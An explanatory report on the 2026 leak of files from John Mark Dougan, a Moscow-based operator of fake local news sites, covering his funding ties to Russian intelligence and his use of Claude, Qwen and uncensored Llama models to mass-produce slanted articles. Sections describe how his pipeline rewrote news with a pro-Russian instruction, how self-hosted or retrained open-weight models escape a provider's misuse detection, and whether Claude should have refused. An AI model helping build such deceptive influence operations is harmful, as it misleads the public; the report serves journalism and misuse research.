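# The 2026 Dougan leak and the use of Claude in pro-Russian propaganda

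## Who John Mark Dougan is and how fake news sites work

John Mark Dougan is an American who lives in Moscow and runs pro-Russian websites that look like ordinary news outlets. On 10 November 2026 hackers published files from his computers, including chat messages, e-mails, documents and his conversations with two AI systems, Claude from the American company Anthropic and Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported on the conversations a day later. Dougan confirmed to NewsGuard that the files are genuine. *Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site Mimikama that draws on NewsGuard's report, reports that Dougan used both systems to help word his material. For example, Claude supplied phrasing meant to sound natural to French speakers for a planned European website branded around free speech. In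 a request to Claude, Dougan claimed to produce 43,000 articles a month.

Researchers call this kind of work an influence operation, meaning an organised effort to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. They had been following Dougan's sites for about three years before the leak. Much of what they knew about him came from Dougan himself, who likes to answer journalists' questions.

### From Florida to Moscow

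Dougan served in the US Marines and later worked as a sheriff's deputy in Palm Beach County, Florida. *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario* (Sadeghi, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what followed. NewsGuard published the profile after its author had exchanged messages with Dougan at length. NewsGuard is not a neutral source on Dougan. He attacked the company in a March 2023 video, and its co-chief executive, Steven Brill, writes that FBI agents traced two hostile phone calls to him, including one in which the caller posed as an FBI agent. It helps that the profile includes Dougan's version of events alongside the accusations, and that some of its main findings come from other people.

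Dougan sold office telephone systems in Florida and says he first went to Russia in 2013 for that business. He also ran a web forum where anyone could anonymously post grievances and sensitive information about local officials. Officials accused him of publishing the home addresses of 14,000 police officers, judges and others. Dougan denies hacking anything. He says he found a flaw in a county database and got round the state's confidentiality safeguards by analysing the data. Around the same time, he invented a Russian hacker, "BadVolf", and released illegally recorded phone calls under that name. "I needed to blame a fictional person," he told Sadeghi. FBI agents connected the persona to him and raided his home in March 2016. He left that year for Russia, which granted him asylum. In 2018, Palm Beach County prosecutors charged him with wiretapping and extortion, according to Daily Beast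 reporting that Sadeghi cites.

In Moscow he first got by as an IT consultant. *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (Bernhard, 2026), an article for the German newsroom CORRECTIV, dates his work for the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank under Valery Korovin, to 2021 and reports that the think tank financed him. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation for the Russian exile outlet The Insider, describes him as a former regular on Russian propaganda television who had lost most of his standing by 2026.

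In December 2021, Dougan posted a film on his YouTube channel about American bioweapons laboratories in Ukraine. No such laboratories exist, but Russian officials later cited the film when explaining the invasion of February 2022. NewsGuard found that films on the channel were identical to ones that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had paid for and posted before YouTube banned RT's channels. YouTube removed most of these films from Dougan's channel in early 2023.

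Dougan says he works independently. In his videos he appeared as a reporter who could travel "to places where other Western journalists refused to go", and he told Sadeghi that NewsGuard's staff were the ones working for a government. After the leak he gave CORRECTIV a more limited answer. According to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a German summary of that reporting, he said that he is an "adviser" to the Center, that he was not paid for running one of his best-known sites, and that he has no connection to election interference.

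The hacked messages make it hard to believe that Dougan is fully independent. Lyndell reports that in May 2022 a deputy director of the Center asked Dougan to post two links on his Telegram channel, and that Dougan did so at once. Lyndell identifies the deputy director as an officer of Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. One favour does not prove that Dougan took orders for everything he published. An adviser may also think of himself as independent, particularly if he agrees with the people he advises.

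### The EU sanctions

The European Union sanctioned Dougan on 15 December 2025. According to European Pravda's *EU expands sanctions against Russia due to hybrid and cyber threats* (2025), the package covered 12 people and two organisations, including foreign policy analysts from institutions close to the Kremlin. The Moscow Times (2025) also reported that Dougan was among those sanctioned.

The Council of the European Union's short sanctions entry describes Dougan as "publicly accused" of taking part in pro-Kremlin online influence operations from Moscow. According to the entry, he runs one network of fake news websites and supports a wider campaign. Kyiv Post's *Europe Targets Kremlin Disinformation, Cyber Networks in New Sanctions Push*, citing the same document, reports that the sites imitate legitimate media and have carried fabricated stories and AI-generated deepfakes. Faktenfackel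 gives another reason for the sanctions, that he receives Russian support and instructions for influencing elections.

According to Politis' *EU Imposes New Sanctions Over Russian Hybrid Threats and Disinformation*, a listing freezes any assets a person has in the EU and forbids EU citizens and companies to give that person money or economic resources. The practical effect may be small for Dougan, who lives in Moscow. Governments make these decisions without a trial, so the listing is not a verdict, and the words "publicly accused" refer to what journalists and researchers had already published. The Council's entry is good evidence of what EU governments were willing to endorse, but checking whether the accusation is true requires looking at the sites.

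### A mansion in Vero Beach

In November 2023, during a routine search for Russian disinformation, Sadeghi came across DCWeekly, a site that advertised itself as a hub for news about Washington politics. One of its articles reported that the United States had bought a mansion in Vero Beach, Florida, for the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Another, about a Ukrainian military unit recruiting in France, appeared under the name Jessica Devlin, whom the site described as a "distinguished and highly acclaimed journalist".

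Both the purchase and Devlin were made up, and DCWeekly had no office in Washington. Researchers at Clemson University found that the site ran from Moscow, on an internet address belonging to Dougan. When Sadeghi asked Dougan about the site, he denied any affiliation with it.

Most readers would have had little reason to believe the mansion story if it had appeared on an anonymous blog. The website around it is meant to make it more believable. An operator building such a site starts with a name that sounds like a local paper. NBC News' *Russian disinformation sites linked to former Florida deputy sheriff, research finds* (2024) lists New York News Daily and Boston Times alongside DC Weekly. Sadeghi grew suspicious partly because she worked as a journalist in Washington and knew the local press. A reader in Ohio or France can't be expected to know whether Boston has a paper called the Boston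 Times.

The operator then fills the site with real news. Software rewords reports from genuine outlets and posts them as the site's own. The operator places a few invented stories among these reports, in the same layout. According to Wannenmacher, the ordinary news gives the false stories a familiar frame, and someone who opens a single article gets the impression of a normal newsroom. A suspicious reader who looks up two or three other headlines will probably find that they describe real events.

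In an undated document among the leaked files, Dougan wrote that a steady flow of rewritten articles would also make his sites more visible in search engines. Each article is another page on the open web that a chatbot can find when it searches for an answer.

Few people visit an unknown local paper by chance, so somebody has to spread the false story once it is online. In *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, CORRECTIV's short English account of the leak, Hock (2026) mentions a network of influencers who pass the stories on, sometimes to large audiences. An influencer who links to what looks like an American newspaper is more convincing than one who only makes the claim.

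The rewritten real news is also slanted. CORRECTIV found that Dougan's article-writing software included instructions for the AI to write from a pro-Russian point of view. This filler is harder to counter than the mansion story. A fact-checker can find out whether anyone bought a house in Vero Beach, but a report of a real event that leaves out one side's reasons contains nothing so easy to refute.

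Because these sites mix slanted rewrites of real news with invented stories, a count of their articles overstates the number of inventions. If Dougan did publish 43,000 articles in a month, most were presumably slanted rewrites, and only a small part were made up, like the mansion story. Counting only the debunked stories would leave out the slant in the rest.

### Storm-1516 and CopyCop

Reports about Dougan use several names for what seems to be the same thing. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian campaign of staged videos and fake news stories. Microsoft uses "Storm" and a number for groups it has not yet fully identified. CopyCop is the name that Recorded Future, a company that tracks online threats, uses for a network of fake news websites it attributes to Dougan. NewsGuard mostly refers to Dougan's network.

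The names are confused because Storm-1516 is a campaign and CopyCop is a set of websites, so both names fit when a CopyCop site publishes a Storm-1516 story. But the campaign also uses other means, such as the influencers, and can place a story on a website that has nothing to do with Dougan. The EU Council distinguishes between the two, saying that Dougan *operates* CopyCop and *supports* Storm-1516.

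It is unclear whether Dougan took part in Storm-1516's campaign in Germany, and he denies it. In January 2025 CORRECTIV reported that Storm-1516 had interfered in the German federal election campaign with fake news websites and manipulated videos. The German government later attributed the interference to the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. According to Faktenfackel, the leaked data from Dougan's computers contain no concrete traces of it. His article software served sites in several languages, including English, French, Ukrainian and Swahili, but the list of sites has none in German. CORRECTIV still thinks the German campaign resembles his work.

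Hock nevertheless introduces Dougan as the man widely seen as the architect of Storm-1516. This is consistent with the German case if Dougan developed a method that colleagues then used without him. That explanation is plausible, but the absence of files does not establish it because the leaked data are incomplete. Either way, evidence about CopyCop usually concerns Dougan, while evidence about Storm-1516 may concern other people who work for the same Center.

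The Pravda network, a different operation, is a group of pro-Kremlin sites that republish Russian state media and similar sources in many languages. Its operators also publish in bulk, but Wannenmacher warns against equating it with Dougan's work.

### Why it matters where a model runs

Claude and Qwen are language models, AI systems that produce text in response to a written request, called a prompt. A prompt can be a question or a whole news article with an instruction to rewrite it. A person can type prompts one at a time into a chat window, or a program can send thousands in a row automatically. Dougan had written such a program. Bernhard calls it the heart of the campaign, and the leaked data include a simulation of it.

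Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and a user's prompt has to reach them before the model can answer. This gives the company a chance to notice misuse and close the accounts involved. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes operations that its investigators disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with influence operations as one of seven areas of harm. Anthropic writes that it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It can still miss misuse, because some requests, such as making a paragraph sound more natural in French, are ones that thousands of honest users make every day.

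None of this applies to an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the maker of an open-weight model publishes them as files that anyone can download. Users can then run the model on their own computers, where the maker can't see their prompts and has no account to close. They can also alter the model, for instance by training it further until it stops refusing requests. CopyCop seems to have used open-weight models before the leak. Recorded Future (2025) identified two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, that the network was likely using to write articles. Both are small enough to run on a good home computer.

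Alibaba offers Qwen as an online service and also publishes the weights of many versions, so we can't tell from Dougan's use of Qwen alone which company, if any, could have noticed what he was doing. If he used the online service, his prompts passed through Alibaba's servers, and it is fair to ask what the company noticed and whether it acted. If he ran the published weights on a server rented from another firm, only that firm had any chance of noticing. If he ran Qwen on his own machines, no company could have seen or stopped what he was doing, and the record would have stayed on his computers until someone broke into them.

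## The hacked files, where they came from and who was paying

The hackers who put Dougan's files online on 10 November 2026 have not given their names. Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026), which summarizes Justin Ling's 27 November column in the Toronto Star, describes them as a pro-Ukrainian group that calls itself BORSCHT. *Máme toho o Česku víc* ("We have more on Czechia"), an article in the Czech online magazine Voxpot, reports that the archive contains tens of thousands of private messages.

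Two newsrooms, CORRECTIV and The Insider, saw the material before its release. The Insider published its Russian article on the afternoon of the release, and CORRECTIV followed the next morning. CORRECTIV's source asked to stay anonymous. According to Bernhard, the source supplied the data as a reconstructed desktop, with chats from several messaging apps, e-mails, documents, photos and browser data. The source also said that the data are incomplete.

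A reconstructed desktop lets reporters open a chat or a folder much as Dougan would have, but it is less useful for proving that a file is original. For that, investigators normally use a forensic image, an exact copy of a disk that includes deleted files and system logs. They record a checksum when they make the copy, and the checksum no longer matches if anyone later changes a single character. Whoever builds a reconstruction chooses what to include, and outsiders can't tell what they left out.

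The hackers declined to answer most of a long list of questions from Voxpot, but hinted that they know far more about Dougan's Czech connections than they have shown. Asked why they had released the data to everyone instead of only to journalists or intelligence services, they called the archive a mirror of one man, which works only if it is accurate. They added that they did not want to hurt him. That is hard to believe, since they posted his private messages online and The Insider's link to the archive leads to an X account whose name mocks his old "BadVolf" persona.

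### Are the files genuine?

CORRECTIV checked samples from the archive and compared them with other data as far as it could. It also contacted a person whose e-mail appears in the files, who confirmed sending it to Dougan. Faktenfackel considers the result a solid lead but not proof that would stand up in court, because CORRECTIV's checks were not a complete, independent examination.

Ling could make a better check because he had traded messages with Dougan himself. According to Raw Story, he found their conversation in the files, hundreds of messages going back more than three years. Ling presumably still had his own copy, so there was a good chance he would notice if the hackers had altered the conversation. Hundreds of messages are also much harder to invent than one e-mail.

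Unfortunately, this is mostly evidence about the messages a forger would have had the least reason to alter. Someone who wanted to plant a false story in the archive would leave a journalist's messages alone and alter a chat with a Russian intelligence officer, who is unlikely to come forward with the original.

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, uses the term "tainted leaks" for stolen documents that are altered before publication. Munk School's *Tainted Leaks Disinformation and Phishing with a Russian Nexus* summarises the group's evidence from an earlier case, in which the victim was a prominent journalist and critic of Russia. A pro-Ukrainian group could do the same to a Russian propagandist. None of the newsrooms that worked with the Dougan archive has reported finding a forged message. Adding a sentence to a real chat would be far easier than inventing years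 of chats that are consistent with each other and with outsiders' records, so it is reasonable to trust findings based on many messages over several years more than any one striking line.

Some of the e-mails could be tested further. Many mail providers attach a cryptographic signature to each message they send, and the signature stops matching if anyone edits the text. CORRECTIV does not mention such a test in its note on where the leak came from. Much of the evidence about money and handlers is in chats, which usually carry nothing comparable once copied out of the app.

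NewsGuard reported in November that Dougan had confirmed the files were genuine, but Voxpot wrote on 7 December that he had denied it. He may have changed his mind after seeing the coverage, or he may accept some of the files and dispute others. Dougan isn't a reliable witness, so neither statement settles the question, though a confirmation would normally count for more because it hurts the person who makes it. He denied any affiliation with DCWeekly while the site was running from his own internet address. Lyndell reports that he has also claimed to be Guccifer 2.0, the supposed lone hacker who released Democratic Party documents in 2016. American prosecutors say GRU officers used that name.

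Even if Dougan's messages are genuine, some of their claims may be false, since he had reasons to exaggerate to people who might pay him. Raw Story mentions that he bragged to a contact in Russian intelligence about a release on Ukrainian biolabs by Tulsi Gabbard, a former US director of national intelligence. If that message is real, Dougan wanted credit for the release, but his chats can't establish whether he deserved any.

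### What the Center paid for

Dougan's dealings with the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which the ultranationalist ideologue Alexander Dugin co-founded, began in 2021. The Center was planning a new foundation, and Bernhard reports that Dougan was supposed to look after its website and video streams. Bernhard counts Dougan as a member of Korovin's team, which meets every few weeks in an office in central Moscow.

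People around the Center also helped Dougan settle in Russia. When he applied for a residence permit in July 2022, he had to show a bank balance of 165,000 roubles, just under $2,000. He did not have the money, so a friend sent him 70,000 roubles so that his statement would look right. Lyndell reports that another friend, Alexei Kiristayev, helped him collect and file the papers. Bernhard lists Kiristayev among the people at the Center.

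The payments went through Yuri Khoroshevsky, one of the Center's staff, whom The Insider calls Khoroshenky. Hock reports that in 2022 and 2023 Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof-of-payment documents for running the fake websites. According to Faktenfackel, Khoroshevsky announced a transfer on 24 August 2022 and soon afterwards sent a receipt for 108,000 roubles (about €1,500) "for August and the equipment".

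These are small sums for a campaign that European governments treat as a serious threat. In 2025 Dougan complained of a budget of about $3,000 a month, and Lyndell concludes that he did all his work for virtually no money. This is compatible with Hock's receipts if most of the money went on servers and equipment, so that the Center covered the websites' costs but paid Dougan little. However, "for August" does sound like a regular monthly payment. Dougan's complaint also weakens his claim to work independently, because it implies that someone else set his budget.

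Dougan's replies to CORRECTIV do not contradict most of this. He called himself an adviser who was not paid for running DC Weekly. He also said that he had never accepted money from anyone named Yuri, but would gladly take money from the GRU if it wanted to offer him any. Faktenfackel points out that the denial is narrow. Dougan did not deny that the Center paid him or that he received money from other senders, and he did not address the receipts. A receipt in a chat shows that Khoroshevsky told Dougan about a transfer, but it need not name Khoroshevsky as the sender. The simplest check would be Dougan's bank records for late August 2022.

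Some of the money that passed between Dougan and Russian intelligence may not have been pay. Lyndell writes that Dougan became "a miniature cryptocurrency exchange for the GRU". If so, he may have been exchanging some of the money for someone else, and adding up every payment in the archive would overstate his income. The receipt from August 2022 is better evidence of pay than a transfer alone, because it states what the money was for.

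### Was Khoroshevsky a GRU officer?

The files are good evidence that the Center supported Dougan. The claim that Russian military intelligence also supported him depends on who Khoroshevsky was, and the files are much weaker evidence of that.

Lyndell states as fact that Khoroshevsky, the deputy director who asked Dougan to post the two links in May 2022, was an officer of GRU Unit 29155 working under cover at the Center. For the job at the Center, Lyndell links to the programme of an October 2022 conference, which can support the cover job but not the secret one. Hock is more careful and credits the GRU post to "prior media reports". Faktenfackel traces it to a single Washington Post report and says the leak does not prove it. Voxpot's *Peníze z Pekingu, správce z Moskvy* ("Money from Beijing, a manager from Moscow"), an earlier article based on the files, also refers to European intelligence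 services and links to the Post. Readers who see the claim in several languages could easily mistake it for several independent findings, but most of them go back to the same article. The Insider may be an exception, as it has investigated Unit 29155 for years and could have its own grounds.

Catherine Belton reported in the Post in October 2024 that Dougan was working directly with Russian military intelligence on deepfakes and false stories aimed at Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. Dissent (2024) reprinted the opening of her article on the blog DataBreaches.Net, in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*. Belton had reviewed Russian documents, obtained by a European intelligence service, which showed that a GRU officer funded Dougan. Some of the payments came after the spring of 2024, when his fake news sites began having trouble accessing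 Western AI systems and he needed another way to generate material. This would fit Recorded Future's finding that his network probably used "uncensored" versions of Llama 3. Bangor Daily News (2024) summarized the Post's article and included a denial from Dougan.

The Post's documents and the hacked files support the same conclusion, and they reached journalists by different routes, which makes a complete fabrication less likely. But the suppliers, a European intelligence service and a pro-Ukrainian hacking group, both have an interest in exposing Russian operations. We don't know how the service got its documents, and it might have taken them from the same computers. Anyone tampering with the archive in 2026 could also have read the Post first and made sure the files included the name it had reported.

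A payment that appeared in both collections with the same date and amount would be much more convincing. The payments described so far mostly come from different periods, since Hock's receipts date from 2022 and 2023 and Belton placed some of the payments she reported after the spring of 2024. The hacked files therefore do more to document earlier years than to confirm the payments in Belton's article. More people can also examine the hacked files. Readers of the Post had to rely on Belton's description of documents they could not see, whereas Voxpot went through the archive and found a Czech connection nobody had described before.

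Dougan's reaction to Belton's article is also in the files. He loved the photo and sent the article to all his friends and even to people he barely knew. According to Lyndell, he became convinced that a close friend had leaked the information to the Post, and he was angry enough to consider suing. His belief that there was a leak is some evidence that at least part of the story is true, but it is weak evidence because he may have thought the friend had lied to the journalists.

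Governments also link the Center to the GRU. Bernhard cites American and European authorities for this. In December 2025, the German government summoned the Russian ambassador over its case against Russia, which drew on analyses by Germany's domestic and foreign intelligence services. These services may well have much better evidence than the journalists do, such as intercepted calls or personnel records, but they seldom publish it, so outsiders have to judge the claim by the record of those making it.

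The same caution applies to statements about what Unit 29155 did before Dougan became involved. In the English version of the article, Lyndell writes that the unit had been promoting the biolabs story since 2018. The Russian original, *Неуловимый Джо* (Линделл, 2026) ("Elusive Joe"), makes the stronger claim that the unit invented the story that year. Dougan's chats from 2022 are unlikely to show who invented it four years earlier.

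### The contact called "Vlad FSB"

Dougan also dealt with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Faktenfackel describes a November 2024 message on the app Signal from a contact named "Vlad FSB". The contact wrote that they could propose working on other countries, and named Germany, France, Poland and Britain. He added that Germany would soon hold elections and that it was possible to help "pro-Russian forces" there. The Insider identifies the contact as Vladislav Yevsyukov, an FSB employee.

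If Dougan chose the label himself, as people normally do with their contacts, it is evidence that he believed he was talking to the FSB. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Khoroshevsky's GRU post because it does not depend entirely on an outside agency's word. Dougan could have been wrong about the man, but believing he was dealing with Russian intelligence is enough to undermine his long-standing denial of any ties to the Russian government. The relationship seems to have been friendly. Raw Story reports that Dougan recorded a birthday greeting for his FSB handler in June 2026.

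The message is much weaker evidence about the German election, because it contains only a suggestion for future work.

### Quarrels with his employers

By 2026 Dougan was unhappy with Russia and with the people he worked for. Bernhard reports that the chats show him falling out with his superiors over several years. Lyndell reports that he complained about how little he earned and threatened to move to Belarus. Voxpot quotes him as saying he'd "had enough of Russia".

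The angriest messages are about internet restrictions. In March 2026 Roskomnadzor, the Russian communications regulator, began officially blocking Telegram and tightened its limits on VPNs, which people use to get around blocks. Dougan wrote to his Moscow friends that he was almost ready to call on citizens "to rise up against this extreme censorship". He planned a campaign against what he called the Nazis running the regulator. Korovin tried to calm him down, writing that it wasn't worth moving to Russia "just to end up in ...", since Dougan could have done that in America, and that they would discuss it when they met.

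Part of this was probably practical, because Dougan ran dozens of foreign websites from Moscow and needed a working connection to the outside world. The Russian state was cutting that connection off while people close to the state were paying his bills. The quarrel also makes Dougan look less like an employee who simply did as he was told, since he argued with Korovin, insulted a government agency in writing and apparently kept working. Korovin's side comes from the hacked messages, and neither he nor the Russian government seems to have responded publicly to the reports.

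Voxpot found that from February 2026 Dougan also managed GNEWS.cz, a pro-Chinese Czech website, and four related sites. He moved them to new servers, built them an app, set up automatic translation into eight languages and monitored their traffic. The leaked messages indicate that GNEWS.cz republished articles from the state-owned China Media Group in Czech and that the Chinese embassy in Prague paid it thousands of dollars for advertising banners. It is unclear how much of this money, if any, went to Dougan. Because a website in his files was not necessarily a Russian project, counting the sites he ran for the Center requires checking who paid for each one.

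## What the files show about Claude, Qwen and the 43,000 articles

Dougan typed the figure of 43,000 articles a month himself, in a conversation with Claude, to describe his own output. It doesn't show how much Claude produced, and other evidence suggests that a different model wrote most of what appeared on his sites, at least until the end of 2025.

NewsGuard's report of 11 November 2026 is the main source on the conversations. Wannenmacher's account of it is second-hand, and he notes that Mimikama relied on published investigations and did not examine the full archive. His account is good enough to outline what Dougan asked for, but less useful for judging how Claude and Qwen responded, because that depends on the exact wording of the requests and answers.

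### What Dougan asked Claude and Qwen to do

The best-documented request concerns a website that Dougan was planning for Europe. The site would appeal to freedom of expression, and Claude suggested wording meant to sound natural to French speakers. Readers may overlook an awkward sentence in one of dozens of news items, but clumsy French in the introduction to a supposedly French publication would show them that it was fake. Without Claude, Dougan would probably have needed a French speaker he could trust.

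Whether Claude should have refused depends on what else was in the conversation. If Dougan only pasted in a few sentences about free speech and asked for better French, Claude had nothing to object to. If he explained that he ran dozens of news sites under invented names, Claude had a good reason to refuse.

The request with the 43,000 figure suggests that Dougan sometimes told Claude about the scale of his work. The number alone is not a clear warning, because a marketing company or a news aggregator could truthfully mention a similar figure. It would be much more incriminating if the request also said that the articles were pro-Russian and the newspapers did not exist, but Wannenmacher reports the number without the rest of the request.

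There is less evidence about Qwen than about Claude. Wannenmacher writes that Dougan used both systems to word content, among other things, and the French phrasing came from Claude. It would therefore be a mistake to assume a clear division of work, such as Claude handling the polished texts and Qwen the crude ones.

Wannenmacher doesn't report when the conversations took place, which versions of the models Dougan used or whether either model ever refused. If Claude refused a request and Qwen then carried it out, Anthropic's safeguards worked, but Dougan got what he wanted from another model. If Claude helped after Dougan had openly described a propaganda network, the safeguards failed. It's impossible to tell which happened from the finished text, because either sequence could have produced the same French paragraph.

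### A program that filled more than 40 websites

The articles came from software that Dougan developed himself. According to Wannenmacher, CORRECTIV found that the program used AI to fill more than 40 websites with thousands of articles.

Software of this kind sends each news report to a language model with the same instruction and publishes the response. Dougan had to write his pro-Russian instruction only once, and the model then slanted each report without anyone deciding how. Wannenmacher notes that the desired result was fixed before the rewriting began.

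Dougan claimed a rate of 43,000 articles a month, which is about one a minute, day and night. At anything like that rate, he could not have read what his program published, whereas in a chat he would read each answer and could ask for changes. Rewriting a single day's reports by hand, at ten minutes each, would take around 240 hours, or 30 people working eight-hour shifts.

The program needed a language model, and the chats with Claude and Qwen don't establish which one it used. An operator can often swap models without rebuilding the rest of the software, so the program may have used several over the years. The simulation in the archive, which Bernhard mentions, can show what the program was built to do, but the program's logs or the websites would be better evidence of how many articles it published.

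### Which model wrote most of the articles?

The best evidence that another model did most of the writing dates from before the leak. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), a report by Recorded Future's research team, Insikt Group, concluded that the network was very likely running uncensored Llama models on its own servers instead of paying for a commercial service.

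Some of that evidence came from Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that "there are no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and called for models trained from a Russian perspective. In an interview with French media, which Insikt Group dates to June 2025, he claimed that he was not relying on commercial models. Dougan enjoys showing off, and he may have wanted to seem independent of Western companies. His claim is easier to dismiss than the footage, which also showed one of his scripts calling a program that people use to run language models on their own machines.

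Wannenmacher mentions a leaked file in which Dougan sought Russian news archives to adapt a language model, and adds that CORRECTIV could not tell whether he ever sent the request. Insikt Group reports that Dougan said at the round table that he had asked TASS, the Russian state news agency, for articles to use in this way. The file and his statement may refer to different requests, but both describe the same plan.

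That plan is called fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen texts to change how it writes or answers. Doing this without a company seeing it requires an open-weight model, such as Llama or many versions of Qwen, and Claude is not one. So if Dougan carried out his plan, the model writing his articles would not have been Claude.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) tested the Llama explanation on the articles themselves. It compared 2,646 French articles from 84 websites in the network, covering December 2024 to December 2025, with 2,385 articles by human journalists in the mainstream French press.

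When a language model rewrites a text, it tends to change less if a model wrote the original, presumably because the wording is already close to what it would have produced. To test for this, the researchers had seven models rewrite both sets of articles, using seven different prompts, and measured how similar each rewrite was to its original. They counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. Identical texts score 1, and completely different texts score 0. If Llama had written the propaganda, its rewrites should score higher on the propaganda than on the newspaper articles.

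All three Llama-based models in the test behaved as predicted, as did Mistral, an open-weight model from a French company, and Zephyr, which is based on Mistral. Mistral showed the strongest effect, although nobody had suspected it and the researchers had included it only for comparison. Google's Gemma showed the reverse of the predicted pattern, and Qwen showed no significant difference.

The results are consistent with the use of Llama, but Mistral's score means the test can't identify one model. It may partly be separating machine-written propaganda from newspaper articles written by people, whichever model was used. The two sets also differ in purpose and style, as the researchers acknowledge, which could affect how heavily a model edits them. The result for Qwen is weak evidence about Dougan's conversations because the researchers used a small version from 2024, and he could have been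 using a newer and much larger one.

Icard and colleagues did not test Claude. Other researchers could run the same comparison with Claude, since the method requires only a model's rewritten text, not access to its inner workings. This would be worth doing, preferably with articles from 2026, because the existing collection ends more than eleven months before the leak and Dougan could have changed models in that time.

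In 2024 and 2025, open-weight models probably wrote most of the articles, and any help from Claude was probably with particular texts and plans. I am much less confident in any answer for 2026.

Dougan clearly had access to Claude at some point, and he could have connected his program to it. Qwen is a somewhat better candidate to replace Llama because he could have run it on his own machines and retrained it. This is a guess based on what he had said he wanted.

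Claude could also have contributed without writing any articles. Many programmers use it to write and repair software. If Dougan used it to build or maintain his publishing program, its contribution to the 43,000 articles would be indirect but much larger than a few French phrases. Anyone with the archive could check by searching the Claude conversations for code. They could also look for a model name in the program's settings, or for Anthropic invoices large enough to cover tens of thousands of requests a month.

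### Did he really publish 43,000 articles a month?

Over a 30-day month, 43,000 articles come to about 1,430 a day, or about 36 per site if 40 sites shared them equally. A local newspaper's website could believably publish that many, so a visitor would not necessarily notice anything odd.

The total is also small compared with the output of the Pravda network, a separate group of sites that republish Russian state media. NewsGuard counted 6.3 million articles on its nearly 300 sites in 2025, or about 525,000 a month, twelve times what Dougan claimed. Copying and translating articles is easier than rewriting them, but a small language model can rewrite a news report in under a minute, so there is no technical reason to reject Dougan's figure.

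The figure is still only Dougan's own statement, and Wannenmacher stresses that Mimikama has not verified it. It is slightly more credible because people have less reason to boast to a chatbot than to an employer. However, people also use chatbots to draft letters and proposals, and then they enter the numbers they want the reader to believe. Dougan may also have been describing what his program could produce at full speed, or what he hoped it would produce after an expansion.

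The French articles that Icard and colleagues collected cast some doubt on Dougan's figure, which implies 36 articles per site every day. The collection averages about 32 per site for the whole year. Many of the French sites went online partway through 2025, but a site publishing 36 articles a day would still have about 6,500 after six months, roughly two hundred times that average. The researchers may have captured only a tiny part of the output, or these sites may have published much less than the ones Dougan had in mind. His output may also have grown in 2026.

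The number of sites also makes a large difference. Insikt Group counted at least 300 websites that the network had set up in 2025 as of September. If 43,000 articles were spread over 300 sites, each would publish only about five a day. The most direct test would be to count what the sites listed in Dougan's program published in a single week. Archived copies might be enough even if the sites are now offline.

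Even if the count is accurate, many of the 43,000 articles may be versions of the same stories. gnidaproject's *Storm-1516 operators are preparing for German election with new fake media network* describes at least 95 German-language sites that carried mostly the same material, which AI rewrote separately for each site. The research group found the same pattern in an earlier network aimed at the American presidential election. If Dougan's 40 sites worked the same way, rewriting the same 36 news reports for each site would produce 1,440 articles a day, almost exactly the rate he claimed.

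That match proves nothing, because dividing a number by 40 and then multiplying by 40 always returns the original number. But the division does show how little source material he would have needed. Translation can increase a count in the same way. On the Czech website Dougan managed, automatic translation could turn one text into eight or nine pages. It is not known whether he counted such pages among the 43,000.

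### Making one man's views look popular

According to Wannenmacher, NewsGuard found from the files that Dougan wanted to spread pro-Russian content in the United States and make his views seem far more widely shared than they were. This would help explain why he repeated the same stories on many sites.

Spreading 43,000 articles a month across forty websites, about a thousand each, makes them look like the work of forty separate newsrooms. A reader who finds the same view of the war in a supposed Florida paper and a supposed Texas paper may take the second as confirmation of the first. The separate rewrites help hide the common source, which word-for-word copies would make obvious.

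This aim also matters for judging Dougan's defence that he is an independent journalist with unpopular opinions. He is entitled to hold and publish those opinions. If he had published them under his own name on one site, readers could have weighed them as the opinions of one man in Moscow. The invented newspapers hide that from readers, which would be deceptive even if every article were accurate and Dougan had never received money from Russian intelligence.

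The files are good evidence of Dougan's intention here, since he had little to gain from inventing it in private. But they aren't evidence that the plan worked, because a count of published articles doesn't measure how many people read them, and an article that nobody opens doesn't make an opinion look popular.

### What the $23,000 could have paid for

Dougan reportedly also said the 43,000 articles cost about $23,000. This figure has weaker support than the article count, which Wannenmacher reports without a price. It is unclear whether Dougan meant a monthly bill, a one-time expense or something else.

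If he spent $23,000 every month, each article cost about 53 cents. If he spent it once and kept publishing at the same rate for a year, he would have produced 516,000 articles at about 4.5 cents each. Only the second figure is close to what it would cost to generate the articles with a language model.

Companies usually charge for hosted models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If the program sent a 1,000-word news report with 200 words of instructions and received a 600-word article, it would have sent about 1,600 tokens and received about 800. In 2025, Anthropic charged $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received for its mid-priced Sonnet models. At those prices, the article would cost about 1.7 cents, and 43,000 of them would cost about $720.

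| Assumption | Cost per month | Cost per article |
|---|---|---|
| $23,000 is a monthly bill | $23,000 | 53 cents |
| $23,000 covers a year | about $1,900 | 4.5 cents |
| Dougan spends his whole reported 2025 budget on articles | $3,000 | 7 cents |
| Claude Sonnet writes everything at 2025 prices | about $720 | 1.7 cents |

The estimate for Sonnet is rough, because longer articles and languages that need more tokens per word would cost more, and prices in 2026 may differ. Even if the true cost were three times the estimate, it would be about a tenth of a $23,000 monthly bill. Most of that bill would have to be for other things, such as servers, images, videos or wages.

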